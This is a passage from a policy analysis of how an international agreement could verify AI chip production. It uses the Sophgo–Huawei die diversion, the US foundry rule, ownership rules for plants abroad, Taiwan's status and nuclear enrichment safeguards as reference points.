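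The designer also usually knows the buyer, whereas the fab may know only which packaging plant receives the wafers. The designer knows the full order too. It may buy logic dies from one company, HBM from three and packaging from two, and each supplier sees only its own part. BIS describes how a customer could exploit this by ordering dies with slightly too few transistors to alert the fab, then hiring a packaging company to put them into a product that exceeds the US performance limits.

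Designers also hold stocks that the plants no longer have on their books. In January 2026 Nvidia had $8.8 billion of finished goods and another $8.8 billion of work in process. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 of its H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025. A declaration by plants alone would record those chips as shipped but would not show that they were still in a warehouse.

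### Who designs, who orders and who owns

Nvidia and AMD design accelerators mainly to sell, while Google and Amazon design them mainly for their own data centres. Microsoft, Meta and Tesla also design their own accelerators, as do smaller companies such as Cerebras and Rebellions. The main Chinese designers are Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head.

Many of these companies use a design-service firm, which turns a customer's design into one a fab can manufacture and often places the order. The main ones are Broadcom and Marvell in the United States, and MediaTek, Alchip and GUC in Taiwan. TSMC is GUC's largest shareholder, so GUC's order book would be a less independent check on TSMC's output than Broadcom's.

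| Accelerator | Designer | Design partner | Who orders production | Who owns the finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Nvidia | None | Nvidia | Nvidia, until it sells the chip |
| Google TPU v7 | Google | Broadcom | Probably Broadcom | Google or an outside buyer |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Annapurna Labs, part of Amazon | Marvell, Alchip or both | Probably a partner | Amazon |

Epoch AI describes Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on the TPU and names Marvell and Alchip among the partners on Trainium, without saying which generation each worked on. It could not use Google's and Amazon's inventories to estimate production because outside partners arrange the manufacturing. This suggests the partners buy the wafers and own the unfinished chips, but the contracts are not public. A cloud company could also buy the HBM itself and send it to the packaging plant.

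Even the last column can change. In December 2025, Broadcom said the AI company Anthropic had ordered racks of TPU v7s from it, so Google may never own some of the TPUs it designed.

Inspectors could count the same TPU twice if Google and Broadcom each filed a declaration, and would not count it at all if each left the filing to the other. The parties should require one joint entry for each product. The company that places the orders would report the quantities, the designer would state the chip's purpose, and both would name the final customer. A joint entry would also separate Google's chips from those of Broadcom's other customers, which outside estimates sometimes mix together.

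### The Sophgo order

TSMC made the die for Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator from 2019 until September 2020, when US sanctions ended the business. Huawei then redesigned the die for SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

In 2023 and 2024 TSMC also made an AI die for Sophgo, a Chinese company. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, Sophgo specialises in chips for tasks such as video analysis and reportedly shares a founder with Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time, so TSMC did not need a licence solely because Sophgo was the customer.

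In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, according to Claims Journal (2025). The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Clarke reports in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find* that TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

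RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei, according to the South China Morning Post. Tom's Hardware reported a lower figure of 2 million chips, which it said were obtained through shell companies. The teardown contradicts, for at least some units, Tom's Hardware's claim that the 910B had nothing to do with TSMC. A year later, TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

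Each 910C has two dies, so 3 million dies would be enough for 1.5 million accelerators before packaging losses. At about 80 dies per wafer, TSMC would have processed at least 37,500 wafers, or 1,500 full lots of 25, and more to make up for faulty dies. TSMC knew about every wafer, but it did not know where the dies would end up.

The US government responded in November 2024 by ordering TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with advanced chips of the kind used for AI. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List and published a new rule for fabs. In April, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay more than $1 billion to settle an investigation. US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of that size would imply sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 for each of 3 million dies.

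No fine of that size had followed by February 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security called Applied Materials' $252 million penalty the second-highest it had ever imposed (*Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS*, 2026). The highest was presumably still the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for shipments to Huawei.

### What a declaration would have caught

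If Sophgo had been a declarant, it would have had to describe the die, state its purpose and name the buyers. It could have lied about all three, and an inspector who read only the form would have seen what TSMC saw, a small Chinese company ordering its own chip.

The lie would have been harder to support with other records. If Sophgo had declared an accelerator, inspectors could have asked where it was buying HBM and which plant would package the dies. If it had declared a chip without HBM, the memory interface on the die would have contradicted the declaration. Inspectors could also have asked to see the finished products. Two or three million large AI dies should have appeared in cards and servers under Sophgo's name, and the company would have needed customers for them. TechSpot argues that a costly AI chiplet ordered by a small company known mainly for its ties to Bitmain should have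 raised suspicions anyway.

These questions would have been useful long before the teardown, since a fab needs about three months to make the first wafers and TSMC filled the order over many more months. TSMC also had its own record of the original Ascend die and could have compared the layouts. But a contract might have prohibited the comparison, and it might have failed anyway because Huawei had redesigned the die.

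A declaration by Huawei would have helped more, if China had been a party and Huawei's packaging plants had been on the list. Inspectors could then have compared the number of Ascend chips with the number of dies from SMIC and asked where the remaining dies came from. Without access to those plants, they would have depended on somebody buying a 910B and opening it.

### The US foundry rule as a working model

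The rule BIS published in January 2025 puts most of the work of checking chips on fabs. Under the earlier guidance, a fab had to be wary of a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS concluded that products with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits, so a customer could stay below the transistor threshold and rely on its own description of the chip.

A logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre-class process or newer is presumed to be a controlled data-centre chip. This shifts the burden of proof to the exporter, which needs a licence if it can't overcome the presumption.

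| Way to overcome the presumption | Terms in January 2025 | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | One of 33 companies that the US government has vetted | More companies may apply |
| Authorised designer | Headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country; no parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country; agrees to reporting | After 31 December, lasts only 180 days from an application for approval, under a rule of April |
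| Fab packages the chip | Fab attests that the package has fewer transistors than the limit | Narrowed in November |
| Approved packaging company | One of 24 companies makes the same attestation | Narrowed in November |

The date in the second row was originally 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security postponed it in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) and predicted that the extra time would lead to 20 more approved designers.

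The original list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. It also includes Boeing and the payments company Block, which do not sell AI accelerators. Alchip and GUC are not on it, although as Taiwanese firms they could qualify as authorised designers. The packaging list includes TSMC, ASE, Amkor, Intel and Samsung, but not the test house KYEC. BIS chose these companies because it trusted them to describe chips accurately, so the lists are a poor guide to who produces accelerators.

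A fab must file a quarterly report on each authorised designer whose chips fall under the presumption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743* requires the designer's name and address, the product names, the model numbers if known, and the quantity sold. The fab must also complete a form with 21 questions about the customer. The questions include whether the customer lacks a website, is ordering more than a company of its size would need, is paying too much, or shares managers with a blacklisted company. A "yes" that the fab can't explain is a warning sign. Sophgo's order would probably have failed the question about quantity, and the company's Chinese headquarters would have ruled it out as an authorised designer.

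The fab does not have to report sales to approved designers. This suits a rule meant to expose impostors, but it leaves out sales to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, whose chips make up most of the world's accelerator output. A production declaration would need the same report for every designer, because inspectors can't match totals if the largest customers are missing.

### The rule's status in 2026

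For much of 2025 and 2026 it was unclear how far the foundry rule applied. The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 BIS said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that the announcement covered the foundry rule itself, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) makes clear that it concerned the Diffusion Rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the government to settle the matter. He wrote that fabs had generally complied, but that they might now be free to send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

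BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with a new regulation on 19 November 2026. It keeps the presumption and gives fabs and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome it when a designer is neither approved nor authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The aim is to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in third countries, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*.

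Summaries differ on the scope of the change. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a worldwide licence requirement for chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorised. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites the preamble, which removes the attestation option for designers with a location or parent company in certain country groups. Israel is in one of those groups, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for unapproved Israeli designers.

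The first effects were severe, if the press reports are right. TSMC told affected Chinese customers to suspend orders at 16 nanometres and below unless they had a US licence, according to Reuters' sources cited in UDN's *美國核准AI晶片銷陸引爆國會調查 台積電對陸先進製程訂單踩煞車*. TSMC also reportedly held some shipments to designers outside China, and a source told Nikkei that the delays would hurt many Asian start-ups. The company has said it will follow the rule but has not confirmed either report.

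### Matching orders with output

A fab's records can show that it shipped every wafer it started, but inspectors must see the designer's order to tell whether anyone needed that many.

Suppose a designer declares an order for 500,000 accelerators, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Assume that 95% of the accelerators survive packaging and that each wafer holds 65 logic dies, of which 39 (60%) work.

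| Item | Needed for the order | Reported by the plants |
|---|---|---|
| Packages started | 526,000 | 526,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 4.21 million | 4.21 million |
| Logic wafers | 27,000 | 30,000 |

The fab's own records would balance, because it started 30,000 wafers and shipped or scrapped all of them. Only the order shows that 3,000 were unnecessary. Those wafers would yield enough dies for about 56,000 more accelerators, which might be packaged at an undeclared plant.

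An innocent explanation is also possible, because the designer would have needed all 30,000 wafers if only 54% of the dies worked instead of 60%. Inspectors would have to check the wafer test records before accusing anyone. They should also compare totals over a full year, because designers build up stocks before they launch a new product.

The check fails if the designer and the fab agree on the same false figure. It also fails if the order itself is false, as in the Sophgo case, because the fab delivers exactly what the customer ordered. Matching orders with output would reveal unexplained production, but finding false purposes would require checks on customers.

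### Keeping shell companies off the list

Unlike a plant, which has an address inspectors can visit and machines its owner can't easily move, a designer may have only an office and some software licences, and its owners can dissolve it after one order. BIS reports persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. If the US government blacklists one of these companies, its owners can register another within days.

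BIS says it makes fabs do the reporting because few of them are capable. A treaty could also take advantage of this by forbidding fabs to start wafers for an AI chip until the designer, any design-service firm and the final customer had filed their joint entry. Inspectors would then learn of new designers from the fabs' order books instead of having to search for them. The condition should also cover large dies declared as something else, because firms could otherwise avoid it by mislabeling their chips.

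If China were a party, the treaty's test for trusted companies would have to depend on a company's record and its openness to inspection, because the American test excludes any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. New companies have no record, so the parties could limit a first order to a few hundred wafers until inspectors had seen the finished accelerators at the customer's site. At 80 dies per wafer, a limit of 300 wafers would have limited Sophgo's first order to 24,000 dies. The limit should apply to the combined orders of all companies with the same ultimate owner, or a buyer could split a large order among a dozen new companies.

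Established designers could probably meet the reporting duty at modest cost, since they already track orders, stocks and deliveries for their accounts. A new US licensing policy in the Federal Register (2026) already requires some of this information from applicants, who must certify how many units of a chip they have shipped in the United States and support claims about supply and foundry capacity with data. Confidentiality is the bigger concern. Orders reveal a product's size and timing months before its launch, so only inspectors should see them.

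Designers and design-service firms should therefore declare their orders, stocks and customers. But a designer's declaration should never remove a plant from the list or reduce inspections there, because a shell company can invent a customer but still needs a real fab to make the wafers.

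## Plants abroad: declared by the host state or the owner's state

Taiwan's TSMC owns a fab in Arizona, and the American company Micron makes HBM in Taiwan. An agreement between states has to settle which government declares such plants. Under a territorial rule, each state declares all the plants on its territory, while under an ownership rule it declares the plants of companies based there, including their plants abroad. The two rules differ only when a company builds outside its home state, as the makers of AI accelerators increasingly do.

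An ownership rule has to define the owner. Foreign investors hold most of TSMC's shares, so a rule based on shareholdings would divide its fabs among dozens of countries. The rule should treat the parent company that runs the plant as the owner and assign the plant to the state where that parent has its headquarters.

### What existing treaties cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also requires governments to declare certain civilian chemical plants. Article VI, reproduced in *Activities Not Prohibited Under This Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, covers facilities on a state's territory or "in any other place under its jurisdiction or control". A state files its first declaration within 30 days after the convention enters into force for it, and another every year.

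For weapons and weapons plants, Article I adds anything a state "owns or possesses". According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the negotiators could not agree whether a state controls a chemical agent if a company it partly owns develops the agent in another country. They therefore applied jurisdiction and control to places instead of objects. On the American reading, places a state controls abroad include its military bases and any territory it occupies. A private company's factory abroad would not normally qualify, and "owns" refers to the state's own property.

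If a chip agreement copied this wording, the old argument would start again, and the parties would have to say how large a public stake makes a plant the state's own. The US government negotiated a 9.9% stake in Intel in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Intel has a leading-edge fab in Ireland. A Taiwanese government fund owns about 6% of TSMC.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses slightly different wording. Its model for agreements with members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), covers nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities "within its territory, under its jurisdiction or carried out under its control anywhere". Control applies to the activity, so the wording could cover a plant that a government itself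 ran abroad, but it doesn't make a government responsible for every private company headquartered in its country.

The closest thing to an ownership rule in either system is Article VII of the chemical convention, which requires states to apply their criminal law to their nationals anywhere in the world. But that duty covers individuals, not companies. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has no ownership rule either, so drafters who want one will have to write it. The draft mostly assigns duties by "jurisdiction", and its article on chip production gives the monitoring to a technical body without specifying which government must declare a plant.

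### Seven plants under both rules

The table applies the rules to seven foreign-owned sites from the earlier lists. The last column gives the output that would appear in two national declarations if both rules applied and nobody coordinated the reports.

| Plant | Territorial rule | Ownership rule | Counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Phoenix, Arizona | United States | Taiwan | Logic wafers |
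| Samsung Taylor, Texas | United States | South Korea | Logic wafers, once production starts |
| SK hynix West Lafayette, Indiana | United States | South Korea | HBM stacks, from 2028 at the earliest |
| Micron Taichung | Taiwan | United States | DRAM wafers and HBM stacks |
| Micron Hiroshima | Japan | United States | DRAM wafers |
| Micron Singapore | Singapore | United States | HBM stacks, once production starts |
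| Amkor Songdo | South Korea | United States | Finished packages |

Double counting would cause false alarms, because inspectors look for missing parts by comparing one stage of production with the next. If the United States and Taiwan both reported the same 1,000 wafers from Phoenix, the world total would include 39,000 working dies that did not exist, assuming 65 dies per wafer and a 60% yield. Packaging plants would never receive those dies, so enough logic for 19,500 two-die accelerators would appear to be missing. It would be worse if each government assumed that the other had reported the wafers, because real dies would be left out of the total and nobody would look for them.

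The rules also fail in different places when a state refuses to join.

| State that stays outside | Lost under a territorial rule | Lost under an ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States | TSMC Phoenix, Samsung Taylor, SK hynix Indiana | Micron's three plants, Amkor Songdo |
| South Korea | Amkor Songdo | Samsung Taylor, SK hynix Indiana |
| Taiwan | Micron Taichung | TSMC Phoenix |
| Japan | Micron Hiroshima | None of the seven |
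| Singapore | Micron Singapore | None of the seven |

If both rules applied, no single state's absence would remove any of the seven plants. But the table includes only foreign-owned plants, so it makes the combined rules look more complete than they are. If South Korea stayed out, neither rule would cover Samsung's and SK hynix's plants there, which make most of the world's HBM.

Declaring a plant can also be much less useful if another production step takes place in a state outside the agreement. In September 2026, TSMC was still flying wafers from Phoenix to Taiwan for packaging. If Taiwan were outside the agreement, inspectors could not track the dies after they left the United States, even if the United States declared every wafer. SK hynix's Indiana plant will have the reverse problem, since it will stack dies from Korean wafers. Without Korean records, inspectors could count the finished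 stacks but could not tell whether all the good dies had reached Indiana.

### Foreign-owned plants in China

TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix have plants in China, and most of those plants make nothing that belongs in an AI production declaration. The product information below comes from company statements, several of them from before 2026.

| Plant | Product | Place on an AI list |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC Nanjing | 16- and 28-nanometre logic | Off, unless it makes AI chips or parts for accelerator packages |
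| TSMC Shanghai | Older logic | Off |
| Samsung Xi'an | NAND flash | Off |
| Samsung Suzhou | Memory packaging and testing | Check for HBM stacking |
| SK hynix Wuxi | DRAM | On under a capability rule, with light reporting |
| SK hynix Dalian | NAND flash | Off |
| SK hynix Chongqing | Memory packaging | Check for HBM stacking |

Wuxi is the only one with a clear case for being listed, though no HBM work is confirmed there. Nanjing's 16-nanometre process misses both the 5-nanometre threshold and the 7-nanometre one suggested for China. But it belongs to the same family as the 12-nanometre process that TSMC has offered for HBM4 base dies, so an output rule would cover the fab if TSMC ever moved base-die work there. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines "advanced computer chips" as anything made at 28 nanometres or finer, which would include Nanjing's chips, but it limits production monitoring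 to AI chips and related hardware.

An ownership rule needs a percentage threshold for plants such as the packaging joint venture in Wuxi, in which SK hynix holds a 45% stake. South Korea would not declare the plant under a majority-ownership test, but might have to under a test of who runs it. Under a territorial rule, China would declare it regardless of who owns or runs it.

### American rules that reach abroad

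A government may be able to make a company report on a factory in another country, since the United States already does something similar to foreign chipmakers in two ways.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip plants in the United States. For ten years after the award, a company that accepts the money may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in a "foreign country of concern" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea). There are exceptions for older types of chip. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) extends the restriction to the recipient's whole corporate group. The recipient must notify the US Secretary of Commerce of any significant planned expansion in such a country, even if it believes an exception applies. If it breaks the limits, the government can recover the full award.

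These terms cover most of the companies on the list of plants. According to the Congressional Research Service, TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, Amkor and Intel all received final awards in late 2024, so the ten years run until late 2034. As of July 2026, the Service had found no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced.

The award agreements are also to address the baseline capacity of a recipient's existing facilities, because nobody can identify an expansion without a starting figure. For a company with fabs in China, this baseline is close to a production declaration for a plant abroad. In comments on the rule, companies pointed out that a fab's designed capacity and its actual output can be far apart, and that output changes from quarter to quarter. NIST left the baseline to each agreement, but a treaty would need to require both designed capacity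 and actual output.

Companies also argued about how much of a subsidiary the group must own. The act sets the threshold at 80% of voting interests. NIST proposed 50% for affiliates but later dropped that definition. For its separate limits on sharing technology, NIST used a test of control, whether direct or through intermediaries. A control test would suit a production declaration better, because a company could get under either percentage by selling shares to a friendly investor.

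The CHIPS Act is not strictly an ownership rule, because the United States is host to TSMC's Arizona fab, not home to its parent company. It used a subsidy to impose duties on the rest of the group. The penalty is also modest for a company of TSMC's size. A company determined to expand in China could repay its award, and TSMC's was worth up to $11.6 billion including loans, little more than three weeks of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

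Export controls gave Washington more leverage over plants abroad. In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for American chipmaking tools bound for advanced fabs in China, including foreign-owned ones. BIS gave Samsung and SK hynix temporary exemptions. A year later it expanded their Chinese subsidiaries' existing "validated end-user" status to cover the restricted tools. Suppliers could then ship approved tools to the named plants without a licence for each delivery. TSMC's Nanjing fab later received the same status.

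In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from the Korean companies' plants at the end of the year, and TSMC soon confirmed that its Nanjing plant would lose it on the same date. BIS said it intended to grant licences to keep existing fabs running, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. One of the withdrawn authorisations, for a plant in Dalian, was still in Intel's name although SK hynix had bought the plant. A declaration that identified plants by owner could go out of date in the same way.

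Annual licences replaced the open-ended status. Around the turn of the year, the press reported that Samsung and SK hynix had received approval for 2026, and TSMC said it had received an annual licence for Nanjing. The companies therefore need new approvals for 2027. According to press accounts in September 2025, the plan was for companies to apply for a year's supply of tools and parts in stated quantities. BIS would learn a good deal from such applications about what each plant was about to do.

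BIS could do this because the tools were American. The plants are in China and their parent companies are Korean and Taiwanese, so neither territory nor ownership explains its authority. The case is good evidence that a government can obtain regular reports on a plant abroad if the plant depends on something that government controls. It is weaker evidence for South Korea's power over SK hynix's plant in Wuxi, although the company's head office and central records are in Korea, which gives Seoul an advantage over Washington.

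Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the American licences would have to fit into a joint system in which any transfer of AI chipmaking equipment within or between member states would at first need the consent of both the United States and China. China would have a say over tools for an American plant, as the United States now does over tools for Wuxi.

### One lead declarant

The two rules complement each other because the two governments have access to different information. The host state can enter the plant, count the machines and question the staff. The owner's state has access to the head office, which holds records of orders and transfers between plants and, at TSMC, data from the company's central manufacturing system.

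The best arrangement is to bind both states but let only one report quantities. The host should be the lead declarant, filing the entry and admitting inspectors. The owner's state would confirm or dispute the entry within, say, 30 days and make the company produce its head-office records. Each site would have a single identification number, so a dispute would add a note to the existing entry rather than count the same wafers twice. If the host were outside the agreement, the owner's state would become the lead declarant.

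The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for dividing this work. When one member has abandoned chemical weapons on another's territory, both have a full legal duty to destroy them, and neither is excused by the other's inaction. But according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the state that left the weapons must provide all the money and technical help, while the territorial state need only cooperate. For chip plants, the host should instead bear the larger share, because an entry is of little use if nobody can visit the plant.

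The main limit on having the owner's state declare a plant in place of the host state is that it cannot inspect the plant. If Japan stayed outside the agreement, the United States could order Micron to report its Hiroshima output but could not send inspectors there. The declaration should mark such entries as unverified, and member states should treat the plant's shipments with more suspicion when they arrive.

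Governments would have reasons to resist. South Korea protects advanced memory processes by law as national core technology, and China restricts the transfer of data to foreign authorities. China might accept an inspector at SK hynix's plant in Wuxi but still object to South Korea reporting on it. The agreement would have to override these laws for declared data and send the reports only to inspectors. But the second signature would make cheating harder. To hide HBM production at Wuxi, China would need SK hynix's managers in Korea, as well as those at the plant, to stay silent. The check would be weaker between close allies, such as the United States and South Korea, because they might agree to overlook the same violation.

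### Taiwan

The combined rule fails when a plant's host state is also its parent company's home state and is outside the agreement. Taiwan is the most important case because it hosts TSMC's main logic fabs and all the CoWoS lines that TSMC runs itself. If Taiwan were outside the agreement, the United States could report for Micron's plant in Taichung, but nobody would report for TSMC's plants on the island.

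Taiwan can't simply sign the agreement, because most treaties have been closed to it since the People's Republic of China took over its seat at the United Nations in 1971. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, Taiwan was an original member of the NPT in 1968 but ceased to be a party after 1971, and it cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention.

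IAEA inspectors work in Taiwan all the same. In 1955 Taiwan, as the Republic of China, signed an agreement with the United States on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, under which the Americans carried out inspections. A three-way agreement, published as *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement* (IAEA, 1972), then passed that job to the IAEA. NTI dates the signature to 1971, while Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission gives 1964, perhaps counting an earlier version. A separate agreement, in *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 1969), covers a research reactor. In 1998 Taiwan accepted the IAEA's stricter Additional Protocol measures through an exchange of letters.

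Taiwan's duties therefore rest on a bilateral deal, a transfer and some correspondence, and they have outlasted its membership of both the UN and the IAEA. They did not prevent all cheating. An opinion article in Defense One (2020) calls Taiwan a top performer on safeguards today, but says it had a relatively advanced nuclear weapons programme until 1988. The programme ended after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States and Washington pressed Taipei to close it, so the American role in the arrangement was more than a formality.

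Scher and colleagues suggest a similar route for chips, in which Taiwan could make a formal arrangement with the new technical body, or declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection. The United States could again be the third party. It and Taiwan already make detailed agreements through their unofficial missions, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* describes a trade deal that the missions signed in early 2026, under which Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States.

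Beijing would probably object to anything that made Taiwan look like a state. When China joined the NPT in 1992, it declared Taiwan's earlier signature and ratification illegal and void. Careful naming might partly address this objection. The IAEA lists the three-way agreement under "China" on its website, and Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization, alongside China, as a "separate customs territory".

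The nuclear precedent is weaker on consent. China did not join the IAEA until 1984, when the arrangement was already more than a decade old. Under the chip draft, China would have a veto from the start. The draft also halts production at any plant that inspectors cannot track, until the technical body approves the tracking. By vetoing that approval, China could put the world's main source of accelerators in breach, at least on paper. The parties should therefore settle the Taiwan arrangement in the original text, so that no party can veto it later.

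A territorial rule also creates a problem because China regards Taiwan as its own territory. China could claim the right to declare Fab 18 in Tainan, even though it has no access to the fab, and reject any entry from Taipei. The declaration could avoid the dispute by listing sites by address and operator, without naming the country. It could also copy the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which nothing the parties do affects their claims to sovereignty. TSMC would then file as a company declarant. Inspectors could come from third countries, since Taiwan is unlikely to admit Chinese officials to its most valuable factories and China is unlikely to trust an all-American team.

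If Beijing refused even that, the United States could require TSMC to report on its Taiwanese plants as a condition of operating in Arizona, much as the CHIPS Act applies to the company's fabs in China. Inspectors would have TSMC's records and could compare them with its customers' records, but would need Taipei's permission to count wafers in Tainan.

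## Precedents: uranium enrichment plants and Schedule 1 chemical facilities

Two existing regimes depend on inspecting a short list of plants. Under the NPT, the IAEA inspects uranium enrichment plants, which can supply either power reactors or nuclear weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the few facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, the group with the fewest peaceful uses.

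### What enrichment plants declare

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. Modern plants raise the share with centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. Operators connect them by pipes into groups called cascades. The same centrifuges can make fuel or weapons material, much as the same lithography scanners can print phone chips or AI accelerators. To make weapons material, an operator would rearrange the pipes or run the product through the cascades again.

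In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other field activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Only about ten of those sites enrich uranium. Those in countries without nuclear weapons are at Gronau in Germany, Almelo in the Netherlands, Rokkasho in Japan, Resende and Aramar in Brazil, Pilcaniyeu in Argentina, and Natanz and Fordow in Iran. Britain and China have each volunteered a plant for inspection. The total depends on whether one counts sites or plants, because Natanz has two plants. The count at TSMC's Fab 18 also depends on the unit used.

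The list leaves out much of the world's enrichment capacity. The NPT lets the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises choose which civilian plants to offer for inspection. Russia has more enrichment capacity than any other country, and its four plants are outside routine inspection. An AI agreement could not copy this exemption, because the United States and China are each most concerned about the other's production.

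An enrichment plant's operator declares three things through its government. Design information describes the plant's layout, capacity and measuring points, and inspectors check it against the building. Inventory lists record the uranium in every cylinder and process area, and flow reports record each receipt and shipment. Inspectors then calculate the material unaccounted for, which is the opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock.

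Inspectors can also check the uranium-235 separately from the total weight. To make an amount P of enriched uranium, a plant needs an amount of feed F = P(p − w)/(f − w), where p, f and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the depleted waste. To make 1,000 kilograms at 4.5% from natural uranium at 0.711%, with 0.25% left in the waste, a plant needs about 9,220 kilograms of feed. The feed contains 65.5 kilograms of uranium-235, of which 45 should be in the product and 20.5 in the waste. An operator who removed some product and replaced it with natural uranium could make the total weight balance, but not the uranium-235.

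The HBM balance described earlier is not backed by a physical law of this kind. It depends on the share of dies that work, which the memory company itself reports. Failed dies drop out of the useful total, whereas uranium waste is still uranium that inspectors can weigh and test.

Even so, nuclear accounts never balance exactly. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the expected measurement uncertainty at enrichment plants is about 0.2% of the material handled. For a plant that takes in 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year, that is 10 tonnes, the amount of natural uranium that the IAEA treats as significant for a weapon. The 0.1% limit suggested above for unexplained HBM dies is therefore stricter than the accuracy inspectors expect at an enrichment plant. It may still be achievable, because chip manufacturers can count dies one by one, while enrichment plants have to weigh uranium.

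### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

Material accounts can't rule out every kind of cheating at an enrichment plant. If the operator diverted declared uranium, the accounts wouldn't balance. But they could still balance if the operator brought in undeclared uranium and enriched it between inspections, or enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Inspectors need to see the cascades to look for the last two violations. The operator of a chip plant could similarly divert finished dies, run undeclared wafers or make accelerators on a line declared for phone chips.

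Centrifuge owners did not want inspectors in the centrifuge halls because a centrifuge's design is a commercial secret and could help another country build a weapons plant. Disagreements over access to sensitive areas delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade (Walker 2017, *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*). The Hexapartite project, which ran from 1980 to 1983, produced the first such method. Its participants were Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan, Australia, the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. A participant quoted in training material from the US laboratory PNNL dates his part in the talks to 1985, perhaps because work on applying the method continued after the project ended.

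The compromise was "limited frequency unannounced access". An inspector who is already at the plant can ask to enter the cascade hall, and the operator must open it within two hours. For a plant of the size then planned, inspectors could do this roughly four to twelve times a year. They follow an agreed route and check that the pipes and valves match the design information, because an operator would probably have to change the pipes and valves to make weapons material. They can also take radiation readings from the pipes to check the enrichment level. Inspectors can do all this without seeing the secret parts of the centrifuges, which are inside the casings.

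The two-hour limit works because an operator can't easily rebuild a cascade in that time, although it can hide documents. Inspectors could use the same method on packaging lines, walking an agreed route at short notice to count the die-placement machines and look for HBM stacks on a line declared for other work, without seeing the machine settings. The method is less useful in a logic fab, where an operator can remove the masks for an accelerator in much less than two hours. Inspectors there would need immediate access to the scanner logs, which are harder to alter than the contents of a mask store.

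The project also shows that governments can agree on inspections without agreeing on their purpose. Other governments suspected that the United States wanted to keep them out of the enrichment business. Germany and Japan disagreed with Washington about whether NPT inspections should look for undeclared activities. The delegations left that argument unresolved and negotiated technical measures instead.

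However, all six countries were allies or close partners, and all of them wanted enrichment to remain a legitimate business. The United States and China would begin with much less trust. Disputes over access also continued after 1983. In 2004 Brazil hid the centrifuges at Resende from inspectors behind screens, and the two sides took months to agree on how much of the piping inspectors could see. A chip agreement should settle the access rules for each type of plant before the first inspection, since operators would otherwise have a strong incentive to prolong the talks.

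### Natanz and Fordow

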